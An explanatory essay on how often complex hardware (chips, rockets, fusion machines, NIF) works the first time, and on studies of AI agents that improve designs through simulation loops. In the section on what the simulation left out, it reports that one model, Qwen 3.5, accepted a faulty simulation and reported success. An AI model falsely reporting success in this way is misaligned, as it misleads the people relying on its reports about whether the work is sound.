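Computer chips ought to be among the easiest complex hardware to get right at the first attempt. Factories measure their transistors thoroughly, so engineers know most of the physical facts they need, and they can simulate the chip's logic before it is made. Most of the remaining problems are mistakes in the design or unexpected interactions between its parts. A chip achieves first-silicon success if the first version from the factory is good enough for production. Otherwise the company has to correct the design and have the chip made again, which engineers call a respin.

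Only 5% of the chip engineers in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, from the chip engineering training site Verification Academy, reports a rate of 30 to 33% from 2010 to 2020, except for 26% in 2018.

The long decline may look worse than it is. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the organisers changed how they recruited participants in 2024, so the figures before and after aren't strictly comparable. That change doesn't affect the fall from 14.4% to 5%, but the latest survey covers just 320 people working on such chips. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* also notes that makers of processors and AI accelerators, which are especially complicated, were strongly represented.

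A success rate can be low even when chips have only a few faults each. If faults occur independently, a 14.4% success rate corresponds to an average of about two serious faults per chip, and raising that average to three lowers the rate to 5%.

Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who presented the survey, doesn't think any single cause explains the fall. Errors in the chip's logic are still a major reason for respins, but engineers also blame firmware (the software built into the chip), power, timing, safety and security. Chips now contain more processors, run more software and have more parts that depend on each other. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* explains that a finished chip can fail because of how everything interacts under real conditions, even when every block is correct and the software runs in a simulated version.

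Chip engineers already use AI to find faults. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants reported using it beyond trials, but only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated into their checking. The survey shows that a lot of simulation, with some help from AI, has not been enough to make chips work the first time, though it can't show whether chips would have done worse without AI.

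### How often rockets work the first time

A rocket's first flight is a harsher test, because one serious fault usually destroys the vehicle. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, which draws on a launch database, counts 40 new rockets that first flew between 2010 and March 2025. Eighteen of them (45%) failed on their first flight. Seven of the 26 that had flown a second time failed on that flight, as did one of the 18 that had flown a third time.

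If each failure rate reflects the average number of serious faults left in the rocket, as in the arithmetic for slips, a flight and the repairs after it removed about 69% of those faults. This is close to the 70% assumed earlier, but the match is partly luck, because the samples are small and 2 of the 13 fourth flights failed. Some of the rockets that failed also never flew again, which makes the later flights look safer.

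More than half of these rockets reached orbit on the first attempt, so it is wrong to say that most new rockets blow up. The Space Review counted 25 successes, 2 partial successes and 21 failures among first launches from Sputnik to 2006, a success rate of 52%, compared with 55% since 2010. An earlier count, Seradata's *Analysis and Data*, found only three failures among the ten new rockets that had flown since 2000 and interpreted this as a sign that new rockets were becoming more reliable. The later figures do not support that conclusion.

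Half a century of better computers and simulators made surprisingly little difference, but the comparison isn't quite fair because many recent rockets came from companies that had never built one before. Experience matters a great deal. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, looked only at developers with at least five successful launches. Their new rockets failed on 15 of 151 first and second flights, or about 10%. Many of these were existing rockets with a new engine or upper stage, so the designers had flown most of the parts before. But experience doesn't guarantee success, and Slingshot's table counts the first flights of Europe's Ariane 6 and Japan's H3 as failures.

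Cross and Vesely, who both worked for NASA, studied why the usual risk calculations made rockets' early flights look much safer than they were. Those calculations add up the chances that individual parts will fail in a rocket whose early problems engineers have already fixed. They leave out much of what goes wrong on a first flight, such as design errors, bad installation, and errors that affect several systems at once and remain because nobody has tested the whole rocket together. For a hypothetical rocket from an experienced developer, Cross and Vesely estimated a 1 in 7 chance of failure on the first flight, falling to 1 in 75 after ten flights without a failure. If the rocket's solid motors and upper-stage engines had already flown on other rockets, the first-flight estimate fell from about 13% to 9%.

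### Machines that worked the first time

Some very complicated machines have worked on the first attempt, as has some smaller hardware designed by AI agents. Perhaps the best example for fusion is Wendelstein 7-X, in Greifswald, Germany. It is a stellarator, a machine whose specially shaped coils produce a twisted magnetic field that holds the plasma. The twist gives designers far more field shapes to choose from than they have with a tokamak, and the Wendelstein 7-X designers used computers to search for a good one. The machine started up in 2015. Sunn Pedersen, Otte and colleagues confirmed in *Confirmation of the topology of the Wendelstein 7-X magnetic field* (2016) that the field had the intended shape to better than one part in 100,000.

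The shape also reduced one kind of heat loss, as the designers intended. In earlier stellarators, a lot of heat escaped even without turbulence, because of the way particles drift and collide in a twisted field. This loss would be ruinous in a power plant, so reducing it was one of the main goals of the design. *Demonstration of reduced neoclassical energy transport in Wendelstein 7-X* presents evidence of the reduction from experiments in 2017 and 2018.

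This is close to a counterexample to the claim that first designs rarely work without new test results. The designers went from calculations to a single full-size machine, and the calculations were right. They could do this because physicists understand very well how a current in a coil produces a magnetic field, and can calculate the heat loss that the designers set out to reduce. Few facts were missing for this part of the problem, and the computer could handle the interactions.

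Wendelstein 7-X still needed many tests. A timeline from IPP, the Max Planck institute that runs the machine, lists tests of a trial coil in 1999 and of a trial section of the cooling vessel in 2000, more than three years before the first stellarator coil arrived. Engineers then cooled and tested every one of the 70 coils before installing it, since nobody could reach them afterwards. They found cavities in the steel casings, cracks and leaks, and many coils failed a high-voltage test and had to go back to the factory. Freire-Gormaly, Gittens and Zhang note that no company had experience making such parts, and that the machine was finished eight years late and almost 100% over budget. If the builders had assembled the coils as they first arrived, the machine would probably not have worked, however good its design.

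The first flight of the Saturn V, on 9 November 1967, is an even more famous success. George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, decided to fly all three stages together with an uncrewed Apollo spacecraft, rather than take the more cautious route of testing the stages one at a time. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the programme, records that everything worked with very little trouble, although the first and second stages had never flown before. Experts can evidently be too pessimistic about first attempts. According to *Stages to Saturn*, officials had expected half of the ten launches of the earlier Saturn I to fail, but none of the 32 Saturn launches, including those ten, did.

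The Saturn V was new only as a complete rocket. Its third stage had already flown on the smaller Saturn IB, and the F-1 engines had been through their 2,000 injector tests. NASA recounts that workers took a year to assemble the rocket and spacecraft and ran into serious problems along the way. NASA's *55 Years Ago* describes months of further tests after the rocket reached the launch pad in August 1967, including a full countdown rehearsal. The rehearsal revealed many problems that the launch team could then avoid on launch day.

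Both projects succeeded with a single full-size attempt because engineers could test the riskiest parts separately, under conditions close to the real ones. Rocketdyne could run an F-1 engine at full thrust without the rest of the rocket, and a laboratory could cool one stellarator coil without the other 69. Engineers cannot test the plasma of a fusion power plant separately, because confining it requires most of the plant.

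## What fusion designers can calculate and what they must measure

A designer can get a rough tokamak design in minutes. Two programs from the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), PROCESS and Bluemira, produce designs that one of its engineers calls "simplistic" in *Challenge 1*, a UKAEA article about designing robots for fusion plants. PROCESS is a systems code. The user states what the plant has to do, such as export a certain amount of electricity, and the code varies the machine's size, magnetic field, plasma density and other parameters until it finds the smallest or cheapest design that meets all the limits in the code.

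One full iteration of a plant's design takes much longer, up to two years, though that figure probably dates from about 2023. The maintenance robots' designers work alongside the plant's designers, but the two groups exchange information slowly and often settle on a design before discovering that the robots won't fit the machine. Much of the time is spent on interactions between parts that people could in principle calculate, so faster design software should shorten it considerably. The engineer in the article was building an AI tool to speed up this work for the robots.

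PROCESS is fast partly because it uses formulas fitted to past experiments instead of calculating the plasma's behaviour from basic physics. An important one gives the energy confinement time, τ, which measures how slowly heat leaks out of the plasma. In the standard version, from the late 1990s, τ falls as the heating power P rises, in proportion to P^−0.69. The energy held in the plasma is P × τ, so it grows only in proportion to H × P^0.31, where H is a correction factor that equals 1 if the new machine follows the formula exactly.

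Existing machines scatter around this formula by about 15%. If a new machine holds heat 15% worse than predicted, H is 0.85, and keeping the same energy in the plasma takes about 1.7 times the heating power ((1/0.85)^(1/0.31)). An AI could not determine the new machine's H by running PROCESS more times.

### Turbulence

Most of the heat escapes through turbulence, small swirls that carry hot plasma outwards. Physicists have good equations for it, but solving them takes an enormous amount of computing. *When heat transport flips* (Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, 2026) describes a simulation of plasma entering the better-insulated H-mode. The researchers raised the heating power in steps and let the simulated plasma react. After 32 milliseconds the flow of heat at the edge briefly reversed, and within a tenth of a millisecond the steep edge typical of H-mode had formed.

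Simulating those 50 milliseconds of plasma took a supercomputer a year. At that rate, a ten-second pulse would take 200 years. The simulation also reproduced the transition only qualitatively, because the measured values were higher or lower than the calculated ones.

A surrogate model, a fast approximation trained on a slow simulator's outputs, could help with the speed. Tom Gibbs of the chip maker NVIDIA, quoted by ITER, estimates that surrogates run between a thousand and a million times faster, which would cut that year to between nine hours and half a minute. But training one requires many runs of the slow simulator, and the surrogate reproduces the simulator's errors. According to Griffin and colleagues, most fusion scientists run a simulation to answer one narrow question, not to build a training set. Most of the codes also contain free parameters that the user has to tune, partly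 by judgment.

Theory can sometimes replace a lot of computing. De Lucca, Ricci and colleagues (2026), in *Theory for the power threshold of the L-H transition in tokamaks*, used simpler simulations to work out why H-mode appears, then derived formulas for the heating power it needs. In their account, turbulence at the plasma's edge drives flows whose speed varies with depth, and these flows break up the turbulent swirls. Weaker turbulence lets the edge get hotter, which strengthens the effect, so the process reinforces itself above a certain heating power.

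At high density, their formula makes the necessary power proportional to a × R^1.1 × B^0.6 × n^1.05, where a and R are the minor and major radii of the plasma ring, B is the magnetic field and n is the density. The exponents all come from the theory, but the researchers fitted the overall multiplying constant to experiments. The formula accounts for 87% of the variation in an international database of measured thresholds, compared with 83% for the older formula, which was fitted entirely to data. The theory also explains why reversing the magnetic field roughly doubles the power needed, and why the power rises again when the density is too low.

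The theory predicts that the new tokamak ITER will need at least 43 megawatts, give or take 11, to reach H-mode at full field, and ITER should have 73. For SPARC, another new tokamak, which the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is assembling in Massachusetts, it predicts 26, give or take 7, and SPARC should have 25. If the errors follow a bell curve, ITER is almost certain to reach H-mode at full field, but SPARC has slightly less than an even chance.

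According to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), the company could also run SPARC's magnets at their full 12.2 tesla without H-mode, or use H-mode at a lower field. In De Lucca and colleagues' formula, the minimum power for H-mode varies with the field to the power 1.75 and the plasma current to the power 0.25, so cutting both to two-thirds would reduce it to about 12 megawatts, well within SPARC's capacity. The theory therefore already helps people choose which experiments to run. The experiments are still necessary because the theory's constants come from smaller or weaker machines and nobody has checked them at SPARC's field.

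Rules inferred from small machines can also be too pessimistic. Since 1988, tokamak designers have used the Greenwald limit, a maximum plasma density that Martin Greenwald derived from small devices. In 2022, researchers at EPFL in Lausanne concluded that larger machines may be able to operate far above it. EUROfusion said that this, if confirmed, would be excellent news for ITER.

### A 59-year-old conjecture about magnetic fields

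Some open questions in fusion are purely mathematical, and AI can help settle them without a fusion machine. For a plasma to stay still, the magnetic force on it must balance its pressure at every point: (∇ × B) × B = ∇p, where B is the magnetic field and p the pressure. Field lines therefore never leave a surface of constant pressure. A good design needs these surfaces to be ring-shaped and nested inside one another. Physicists have long had exact solutions for an ideal tokamak, which looks the same all the way round. A stellarator has no such symmetry, and in 1967 Harold Grad conjectured that, apart from a few symmetric cases, smooth solutions do not exist.

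In September 2026, Gómez-Serrano, Liehr and Taylor disproved the conjecture by proving that solutions without the required symmetries exist (*Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture*, 2026). They wrote a detailed plan for the proof, had GPT and Claude models fill in the technical details, and checked the result in Lean. The same month, Landreman published solutions as explicit formulas (*Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces*, 2026). He found them with GPT-6 Astra Pro and then confirmed them by hand.

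His simplest solution starts from a known symmetric field. A point that follows one of its field lines moves like a weight on springs, swinging once in each horizontal direction and twice vertically on every trip round the ring. Stretching the field by different amounts along the two horizontal axes changes the size of the swings but not their frequencies, so the forces still balance even though the ring is no longer symmetric.

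Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped Issan, Citrin and colleagues (2026) generalise Landreman's solutions by removing a symmetry they still had, in *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry*. This was a narrower contribution than Udinmwen (2026) described in *'It's over, AI won'*, which credited Gemini with disproving Grad's conjecture in a few hours in October. In November, *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture of any knot type* (2026) added solutions in rings tied into any kind of knot.

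These formulas provide exact answers for testing the programs that calculate stellarator fields. Many such calculations assume the symmetry that Issan and colleagues removed, because assuming it halves the number of unknowns. Until October, nobody had an explicit exact solution for checking the programs without that symmetry. But a designer can't tell from a formula for a balanced field whether real coils could produce it, whether the plasma would be stable, or how fast turbulence would let the heat out. The researchers could finish within weeks because they only needed to check their work against the equations.

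### Conditions no machine has reached

Plasma disruptions get more dangerous as machines get more powerful. ITER's plasma should hold about 350 megajoules of heat, compared with roughly 10 in JET, and a disruption can release much of it in thousandths of a second. A disruption can also turn part of the plasma's current into a beam of very fast electrons that can burn through the wall. In theory, the number of these electrons grows exponentially with the current, and ITER's current will be 15 million amperes, far above what today's machines normally use. A safety system that has worked a thousand times on a small tokamak might therefore fail on a large one. SPARC, at 8.7 million amperes, will provide some of the evidence on whether these systems work at higher currents, and ITER will provide the rest.

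Designers also disagree about how widely the exhaust heat will spread. It leaves the plasma in a thin layer that strikes a narrow strip of wall. Extrapolating from existing tokamaks gives a layer about a millimetre thick in ITER, but supercomputer simulations led by C. S. Chang at Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory gave one about six times thicker. The heat on each square centimetre could therefore differ sixfold. Measurements at high current on SPARC and ITER would show which prediction is right.

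Fusion neutrons damage a plant's steel by knocking atoms out of place. They also turn some atoms into other elements, producing helium that collects in bubbles and makes the metal brittle. Engineers can test steel in an ordinary nuclear reactor, but most neutrons there have much less energy and make far less helium for the same number of displaced atoms. IFMIF-DONES, a facility under construction near Granada in Spain, will fire a beam of deuterium nuclei into liquid lithium to make neutrons closer to those in a fusion plant.

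Its specification calls for knocking each atom in a sample out of place 20 to 30 times in under two and a half years. The space for samples at that intensity is about a third of a litre, so researchers will use many tiny pieces. They could test a hundred alloys side by side, but they would still wait up to two and a half years for the first result at that dose. A good model of radiation damage might predict the final state from the first few months, and AI could well help to build one. Researchers would then have to irradiate a sample for the full time to check the prediction.

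Designers have very little margin for error in tritium supply. A plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power burns about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, while the world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms. Each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, which can breed another tritium nucleus if it hits lithium. Some neutrons hit the structure instead of the lithium, so designers add beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when struck by one.

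Suppose the designers calculate that the plant will make 1.05 tritium nuclei for each one it burns, a surplus of 2.8 kilograms a year. If the calculation is 6% too high, the plant makes only 0.99 and runs short by about half a kilogram a year. Laboratories can test parts of the calculation on small blankets, which is the purpose of UKAEA's LIBRTI programme. CFS joined the programme in July 2026, according to the company's *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme*. But until a whole plant is built, the designers can't measure how much tritium gets stuck in its walls and pipes, or how quickly the operators can recover it.

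### What the existing data can teach

A more capable AI might get more out of existing measurements, but Griffin and colleagues describe several obstacles to using them. JET ran for 40 years, but its data isn't openly available, and releasing it may require the agreement of all the original European partners. One expert they interviewed called the data a "stranded asset". Different machines have also stored data and defined the same quantities in different ways. Explanations for odd readings, such as a sensor failure that morning, often exist only in logbooks.

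Simon McIntosh of ITER describes using AI agents to trace old JET files and reconstruct how people operated the machine, which he calls "data archaeology". This work is fairly urgent because the scientists who understand the data are nearing retirement. Griffin and colleagues propose releasing at least 30% of JET's experimental data by 2028.

The greater problem for a designer is that many of the few well-validated shots come from similar conditions. Shots are expensive, so researchers tend to choose experiments that they expect to succeed. Even with perfect records of these shots, an AI would mostly learn about conditions that people have already explored, and a power plant has to work outside them.

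### When the measurements will arrive

SPARC should produce results first. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that CFS was completing SPARC's assembly in August. CFS predicts a gain above 10, which means fusion would release more than ten times the energy used to heat the plasma.

| Machine | What it could settle | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
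| SPARC, United States | Confinement, exhaust and disruptions at high magnetic field | Operation due to start within months of August 2026, followed by a gradual increase in power |
| IFMIF-DONES, Spain | Damage to materials from fusion-like neutrons | Operation from about the mid-2030s, then years for each high-dose test |
| ITER, France | Disruptions, exhaust and self-heating in a much larger plasma | Research operation in 2034 and deuterium–tritium fuel in 2039, under the schedule presented in 2024 |
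| ARC, United States | Tritium supply, maintenance and net electricity | Power to the grid in the early 2030s |
| STEP, United Kingdom | The same, in a more compact shape of tokamak | About 2040 |

CFS tested as much of SPARC as it could in advance. According to Shankland, who works for the company, the physicists who reviewed its early plans doubted only the magnets. CFS successfully tested a prototype of one kind of magnet in 2021 and of another in 2024, and by August 2026 it had tested 13 of the production magnets, with nearly identical results. It can't test the plasma in advance. Shankland quotes the company's head of plasma physics, who expects SPARC to pass a gain of 1 without much difficulty because it is designed for 10. A gain of 1 would show only that the predictions were right to within a factor of ten. But if SPARC reached 10 in the first few months, that would be a success for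 design by calculation and would count against the claim that unmeasured physics usually spoils a first attempt.

The company is already designing ARC, the power plant it intends to build next, before it has that result. In June, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics. Working in parallel saves years if SPARC behaves as predicted, but the company will have to redesign part of ARC if it doesn't. ARC is also due to start before IFMIF-DONES could finish a long test of ARC's steel. CFS is therefore making the vessel around the plasma replaceable, so that the plant can work even if the steel doesn't last. However, much of the cost of the electricity will depend on how often the operators must replace the vessel.

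### The National Ignition Facility

One fusion machine has already gone all the way from a prediction by simulation to a success. The National Ignition Facility at Lawrence Livermore fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The inside of the cylinder gives off X-rays, which blast away the surface of a fuel capsule about two millimetres across. The rest of the capsule flies inwards and crushes the fuel until it fuses. Ignition, as the laboratory counts it, means getting more energy from fusion than the lasers deliver to the target. (The lasers themselves draw roughly a hundred times more than that from the grid.)

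Livermore's simulation codes, built on decades of nuclear weapons research, were among the best in the world, and they predicted that the facility would reach ignition. The facility opened in 2009, and the campaign to achieve ignition ended in September 2012 without success. The best shots released a few thousand joules of fusion energy from laser pulses of well over a million joules. Measured yields were typically three to ten times lower than simulations of the same shots predicted.

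Over the next few years, experiments revealed several causes. The X-rays pushed harder on some parts of the capsule than on others. Ripples grew on the capsule's surface and mixed cold shell material into the hot fuel. Some ripples came from the plastic membrane that held the capsule in place. It was thinner than a wavelength of visible light, but it disturbed the implosion far more than the designers had expected.

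A more capable designer might have anticipated the damage caused by the membrane. It was on the drawings, and later simulations that included it in detail reproduced much of the damage. But the codes could not accurately calculate how the laser light and plasma behaved inside the cylinder, so designers had to fire the laser first and then adjust the strength of the simulated X-rays to match what the instruments recorded.

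The team made progress by changing the design and firing the lasers again. A gentler implosion, which compressed the fuel less but kept it more stable, raised the yield to tens of thousands of joules by 2014. Diamond capsules and a better cylinder raised it further, and in August 2021 one shot released about 1.35 million joules. The team's best repeat of that shot released only about half as much, largely because tiny flaws varied between capsules. The team then made the capsule's shell thicker and the laser pulse about 8% more energetic. On 5 December 2022, the lasers delivered 2.05 million joules and fusion released 3.15 million.

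Shortly before that shot, a Livermore team led by Brian Spears estimated the chance of ignition at 74%. They trained a machine-learning model on many simulations, then used measurements from recent shots to learn how much results varied between capsules. They published the method in *Science* in 2025.

The 74% forecast is much better than the one from before 2012 and gives a more honest account of its uncertainty, but a single success is weak evidence that the number was right. Ignition was only about one and a half times as likely under that forecast as under a 50% forecast. The prediction was also easier than the one the original designers had to make. The model predicted the effect of a slightly thicker shell and a slightly stronger pulse on a design that the team had already fired several times, whereas in 2009 nobody had fired anything like it.

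## AI agents that design hardware by repeated simulation

To improve the design of a metal part, an agent tests it in a simulator, because it can't run the part as it would run software. The agent proposes a shape, other programs turn the shape into a solid model and calculate how the solid would behave, and the agent reads the results and revises the shape. From a single instruction, an agent can repeat this cycle dozens of times, as long as somebody has supplied a good enough simulator.

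### Fifteen simulations of a stent

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) tried this on a stent, a small metal scaffold that doctors use to hold open a narrowed blood vessel. Their stent is a magnesium tube cut into rings of zigzag struts. A balloon inside expands the stent by bending the struts open at their corners, called crowns. Magnesium dissolves in the body over time, but it cracks more easily than the metals in permanent stents, and the damage begins at the crowns, where the metal stretches most. GPT-6 Astra had to reduce this stretching, or strain, without making the opened stent narrower, making it shorten more as it opens, or using more metal.

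For each design, the agent writes a file that can set about 1,650 dimensions, from the width of all the struts to tiny bumps on the edge of one crown. A quick check, which doesn't count against its budget, catches designs that break the rules. Design software then builds a solid 3D model. Over about two hours, a finite-element program divides the model into about 37,000 small blocks and calculates how each one deforms as the balloon expands the stent and the stent springs back. The agent gets a table of the strain at each of the 60 crowns, labeled with the same names as in its file, so it knows which lines to edit. It can also write programs to examine individual blocks. It can submit up to three designs in a round, with reasons and predictions for each, and it sees all their results before the next round.

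The agent could run 15 simulations, including one of the original stent. The researchers scored each design by the level of strain that only six of the 60 crowns exceeded, so that one odd spot couldn't determine the score. In its first round, the agent tried three ideas. Much longer legs (the straight parts of the struts) cut the strain by 15% but left the opened stent too narrow. Wider tips with shorter legs made the strain worse. New edge shapes for all the crowns cut the strain by 24%, and the agent used its remaining 11 simulations to refine that idea, reaching a final reduction of 32%. The calls to the model cost $19, and the run took 35 hours, most of it simulation.

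Most of the agent's designs gave the crowns only two or three different shapes, which take 27 to 40 numbers to describe, so the search was easier than the figure of 1,650 dimensions suggests. An engineer would normally make this kind of simplification before running an optimiser, but here the agent chose it itself. Without a simplification, some standard optimisers would need about 1,650 simulations just to get started, or more than four months of computing at two hours per simulation.

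The researchers gave the same budget to Tosca, a commercial program that improves a part by moving the points on its surface in small steps. It cut the strain by 10% by its third simulation but made no further progress. In an early session, when GPT-6 Astra could change far fewer dimensions, the model had looked at the results for the original stent and suggested, in a single reply, making the struts equally wide all the way round. That reduced the strain by 7.5%. When Tosca started from this design instead, it brought the total reduction to 20%. Tosca was evidently much better at refining a good design than at finding one. Starostina and colleagues used its standard settings and acknowledge that an expert might well have got better results from it.

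### Whether the agent used the results

A language model's training data includes a great deal about stents, so the agent might have found a better design from that alone, without using the simulation results. To test this, the researchers replayed the run up to a certain round and then shuffled the results so that each crown appeared with another crown's strain. The agent then continued twice from the real results and twice from the shuffled ones.

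After the first round, the agent named the three crowns it expected to be most strained in each new design. With the real results, 12 of its 18 choices were among the five crowns the simulation found most strained. With the shuffled results, only one was, about what random guessing would give. Instead, 14 were among the five crowns that the shuffled results showed as most strained. Near the end of the run, when the agent was adjusting individual crowns, both continuations with real results targeted the most strained crowns, and neither continuation with shuffled results did.

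The agent clearly read the results and acted on them, although two continuations of each kind are too few for statistics and its largest change in the shuffled versions didn't follow the false numbers. Its predictions of the strain score also improved, with errors between 0.010 and 0.020 in the first round and at most 0.0035 from the fourth round on, when the score was around 0.11.

The first good idea, however, came from what the model already knew. When the researchers gave it the same numbers without saying that they described a stent, it made a useless change. The agent had both prior knowledge and test results, and a designer with neither would presumably have done badly.

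### What the simulation left out

The agent's two-hour simulation begins with the stent as cut. In reality, a stent is first squeezed onto its balloon, which bends the crowns in the opposite direction from expansion and may start to damage them. A more detailed model, which the agent never saw, includes the squeezing and the damage but takes 17 to 39 hours per design. The researchers used it to check one of the agent's earlier designs, which had reduced the strain by 25% in the two-hour simulation.

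A second simulator also showed a reduction, but it was 14%, a little over half as large as in the first. The most damaged spot began to fail later than in the original stent and had 63% less damage at full expansion. Other measures got worse. The share of the metal in which tiny holes had begun to join up rose from 7.0% to 8.6%, because the new design spreads the strain over more of the stent. Squeezing the stent onto the balloon took about 16% more force, and some of the crowns touched. Nobody had asked the agent to avoid these problems, and the first simulator couldn't show them.

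People also wrote the simulation, and deliberately kept this work away from the agent. They chose the material data, supports, score and limits, and wrote the code that determines which dimensions the agent can change. In a separate test, six models had to set up a whole simulation from a plain description of a bar under tension, whose best shape was already known. Five usually succeeded. The weakest, Qwen 3.5, succeeded in one session out of nine. In three others, it accepted a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing, such as a bar that nothing was pulling on, and reported success. An agent can't discover such a mistake by improving its score, because the score comes from the faulty setup.

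Stronger models will probably take over much of this work, since they already set up the bar correctly. But even a correct set-up involves choices that affect the result. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, had an agent improve machine-learning programs that started either as one large function or as several small ones. On a task about house prices, the best program that grew from one function beat 76% of the entries in a public competition, and the best one that grew from several beat 55%. On another task, the program that grew from one function beat 73% and the one that grew from several beat 87%. An engineer couldn't have known in advance which starting point to choose, although in software it takes little effort to try both.

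### First designs and revised ones

The stent study doesn't show how much the agent would have improved its design just by thinking about it again. BesiegeField, a test built on the computer game Besiege, comes closer to showing this. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), models build machines from standard parts such as wheels, hinges, springs and logs, and the game's physics engine simulates what they do. The models propose designs, revise them without simulation results, then revise them again with results. The table gives the average score of the working machines at each stage on two tasks, throwing a boulder and driving forwards.

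| Designer | Task | First designs | Revised without results | Revised with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Throwing | 8.5 | 8.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Throwing | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.1 |
| Codex, with images | Throwing | 1.4 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Random changes | Throwing | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Driving | 27.9 | 17.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Driving | 3.0 | 36.2 | 26.6 |
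| Codex, with images | Driving | 44.2 | 21.7 | 48.0 |
| Random changes | Driving | 5.2 | 4.1 | 10.4 |

Thinking again without simulation results improved Gemini's score on the throwing task only a little, but seeing the results nearly doubled it. Six of the nine models in the main comparison scored higher on throwing after seeing results, and the other three had no working machines left. The pattern is much less clear on the driving task, where Claude Opus 4 did best before it saw any results.

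The averages cover at most eight machines, and sometimes only two or three. The revisions that used simulation results also came last and took several rounds, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts. But extra attempts can't explain all of the gain on the throwing task, because a program that made random changes and kept whichever design scored highest in the simulator made no progress on it.

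The models often described a sensible catapult but then attached the arm to the wrong part or turned it the wrong way, mistakes that a single test reveals. Human beginners switched between small fixes and starting again, whereas the models tended to keep patching their first design even when it was bad. Most of the models in the comparison date from 2025, and the game leaves out material properties and manufacturing tolerances, so the scores are weak evidence about engineering in late 2026.

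### How quickly the gains run out

In *Frontier-Eng*, Chi, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how designs improve over longer runs. Their benchmark has 47 tasks, including a battery charging schedule, a lightweight steel tower and the controls of a small drone, though many are pure software. Each task starts from a working but crude design that a person supplied, so the benchmark measures only how much an agent improves an existing design. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the typical design by 62 to 73%, depending on the search program around it. Between 89 and 97% of the improvement came in the first quarter of the run.

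In a longer experiment, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B made 500 attempts at every task. The chance that attempt t would beat all earlier ones fell roughly as 1/t. The improvements also shrank, and the tenth was about a tenth as large as the first. The typical task had seven improvements in 500 attempts.

An agent that learned nothing from its results would produce a similar pattern. If it drew 500 designs at random, the second would have a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. Counting the first design, the expected number of new bests would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500, or about 6.8. The number of improvements is therefore no evidence that the model used its feedback.

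A second experiment provides better evidence that building on earlier results helps. The researchers allowed 256 tests on each of ten tasks, run either as one long series of revisions or as several shorter series that each started afresh. If the designs were random draws, this division would make no difference, but 16 series of 16 tests scored 9% lower than a single series of 256. Four series of 64 scored only about 1% lower, and an agent could run them side by side in a quarter of the time.

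A more capable designer can also succeed with fewer tests. In *AutoEnergyDesign*, Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti (2026) asked Claude models to choose the heating, cooling and power equipment for an office building in Naples. A simulator modelled a year of operation for each proposal and calculated its total cost over 25 years. The search started with one heat pump that was too small for the building. After five simulations, the best design from a typical Claude Opus 5.5 run cost €3.77 million. By the end, all ten runs had found the same €3.53 million design, the cheapest that any method found.

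Opus came within 1% of that cost after a median of 18 simulations. The researchers compared it with a program that made random changes and used the same rule to decide which to keep. That program came within 1% in only five of its ten runs, and those took a median of 192 simulations. Since both used the same rule, the difference must come from the changes each one tried. Opus could, for instance, enlarge the solar panels and their inverter together, while the random program could only make both changes by chance.

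Each simulation here takes seven seconds, so running 174 fewer saves little time, and the agent was no cheaper to use once the model calls were counted. If each simulation took two hours, as for the stent, and they ran one after another, the agent would need a day and a half and the random program 16 days. This is good evidence that intelligence can replace a lot of testing, at least where a reliable simulator exists. The advantage isn't always so large. When Starostina and colleagues reduced the stent to a single crown with four dimensions, a good conventional optimiser cut the strain by 9 to 15%, and the language models that used their full budget cut it by 10 to 22%.

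Even with a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, two of the ten runs never came within 1% of the cheapest design. Early on, the agent had drawn a conclusion about the heat pump that stopped being true once it added other equipment, and it never retested it.

### Agents for parts of a fusion plant

Researchers already use this kind of loop to design parts of fusion machines. Stellarator designers usually look first for a good plasma shape, then for coils whose magnetic field would produce that shape.

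Zhang, Meng and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Stage-One Stellarator Optimization*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as an agent to optimize the shape of a stellarator's plasma. DESC, an established program, adjusts the shape and solves the equations for a balanced plasma. The agent manages the search by choosing which earlier shape to continue from, which features DESC may change, how much weight to give each goal and how long to run. The shapes have to pass several checks, including the symmetry of the field, stability, the balance of forces and the sharpness of the plasma's curves. Of 23 starting shapes, five passed every check. After eight rounds of work on each, 19 did, and the typical error in the field's symmetry had fallen by more than half.

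The researchers didn't compare the agent with a human expert or a fixed schedule, so it is unclear how much the language model contributed. The checks also leave out turbulence and don't show whether anyone could build coils for the new shapes. The median value for the sharpest curve fell from 62.6 to 33.0 per metre, just under the limit of 33.2, so the agent evidently went about as far as the check required. If that limit is wrong for real coils, many of these shapes will be wrong too.

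Kaptanoglu and Gil (2026) automated the search for stellarator coils in *A proof-of-concept for automated AI-driven stellarator coil optimization*. These coils push on each other with enormous force, and designers usually calculate the resulting stress only after choosing the coils' shapes. Kaptanoglu and Gil included the stress calculation in the search. In their example, the peak stress fell by about a factor of ten and the maximum coil displacement fell from 16 centimetres to one. The trade-off was a less accurate magnetic field.

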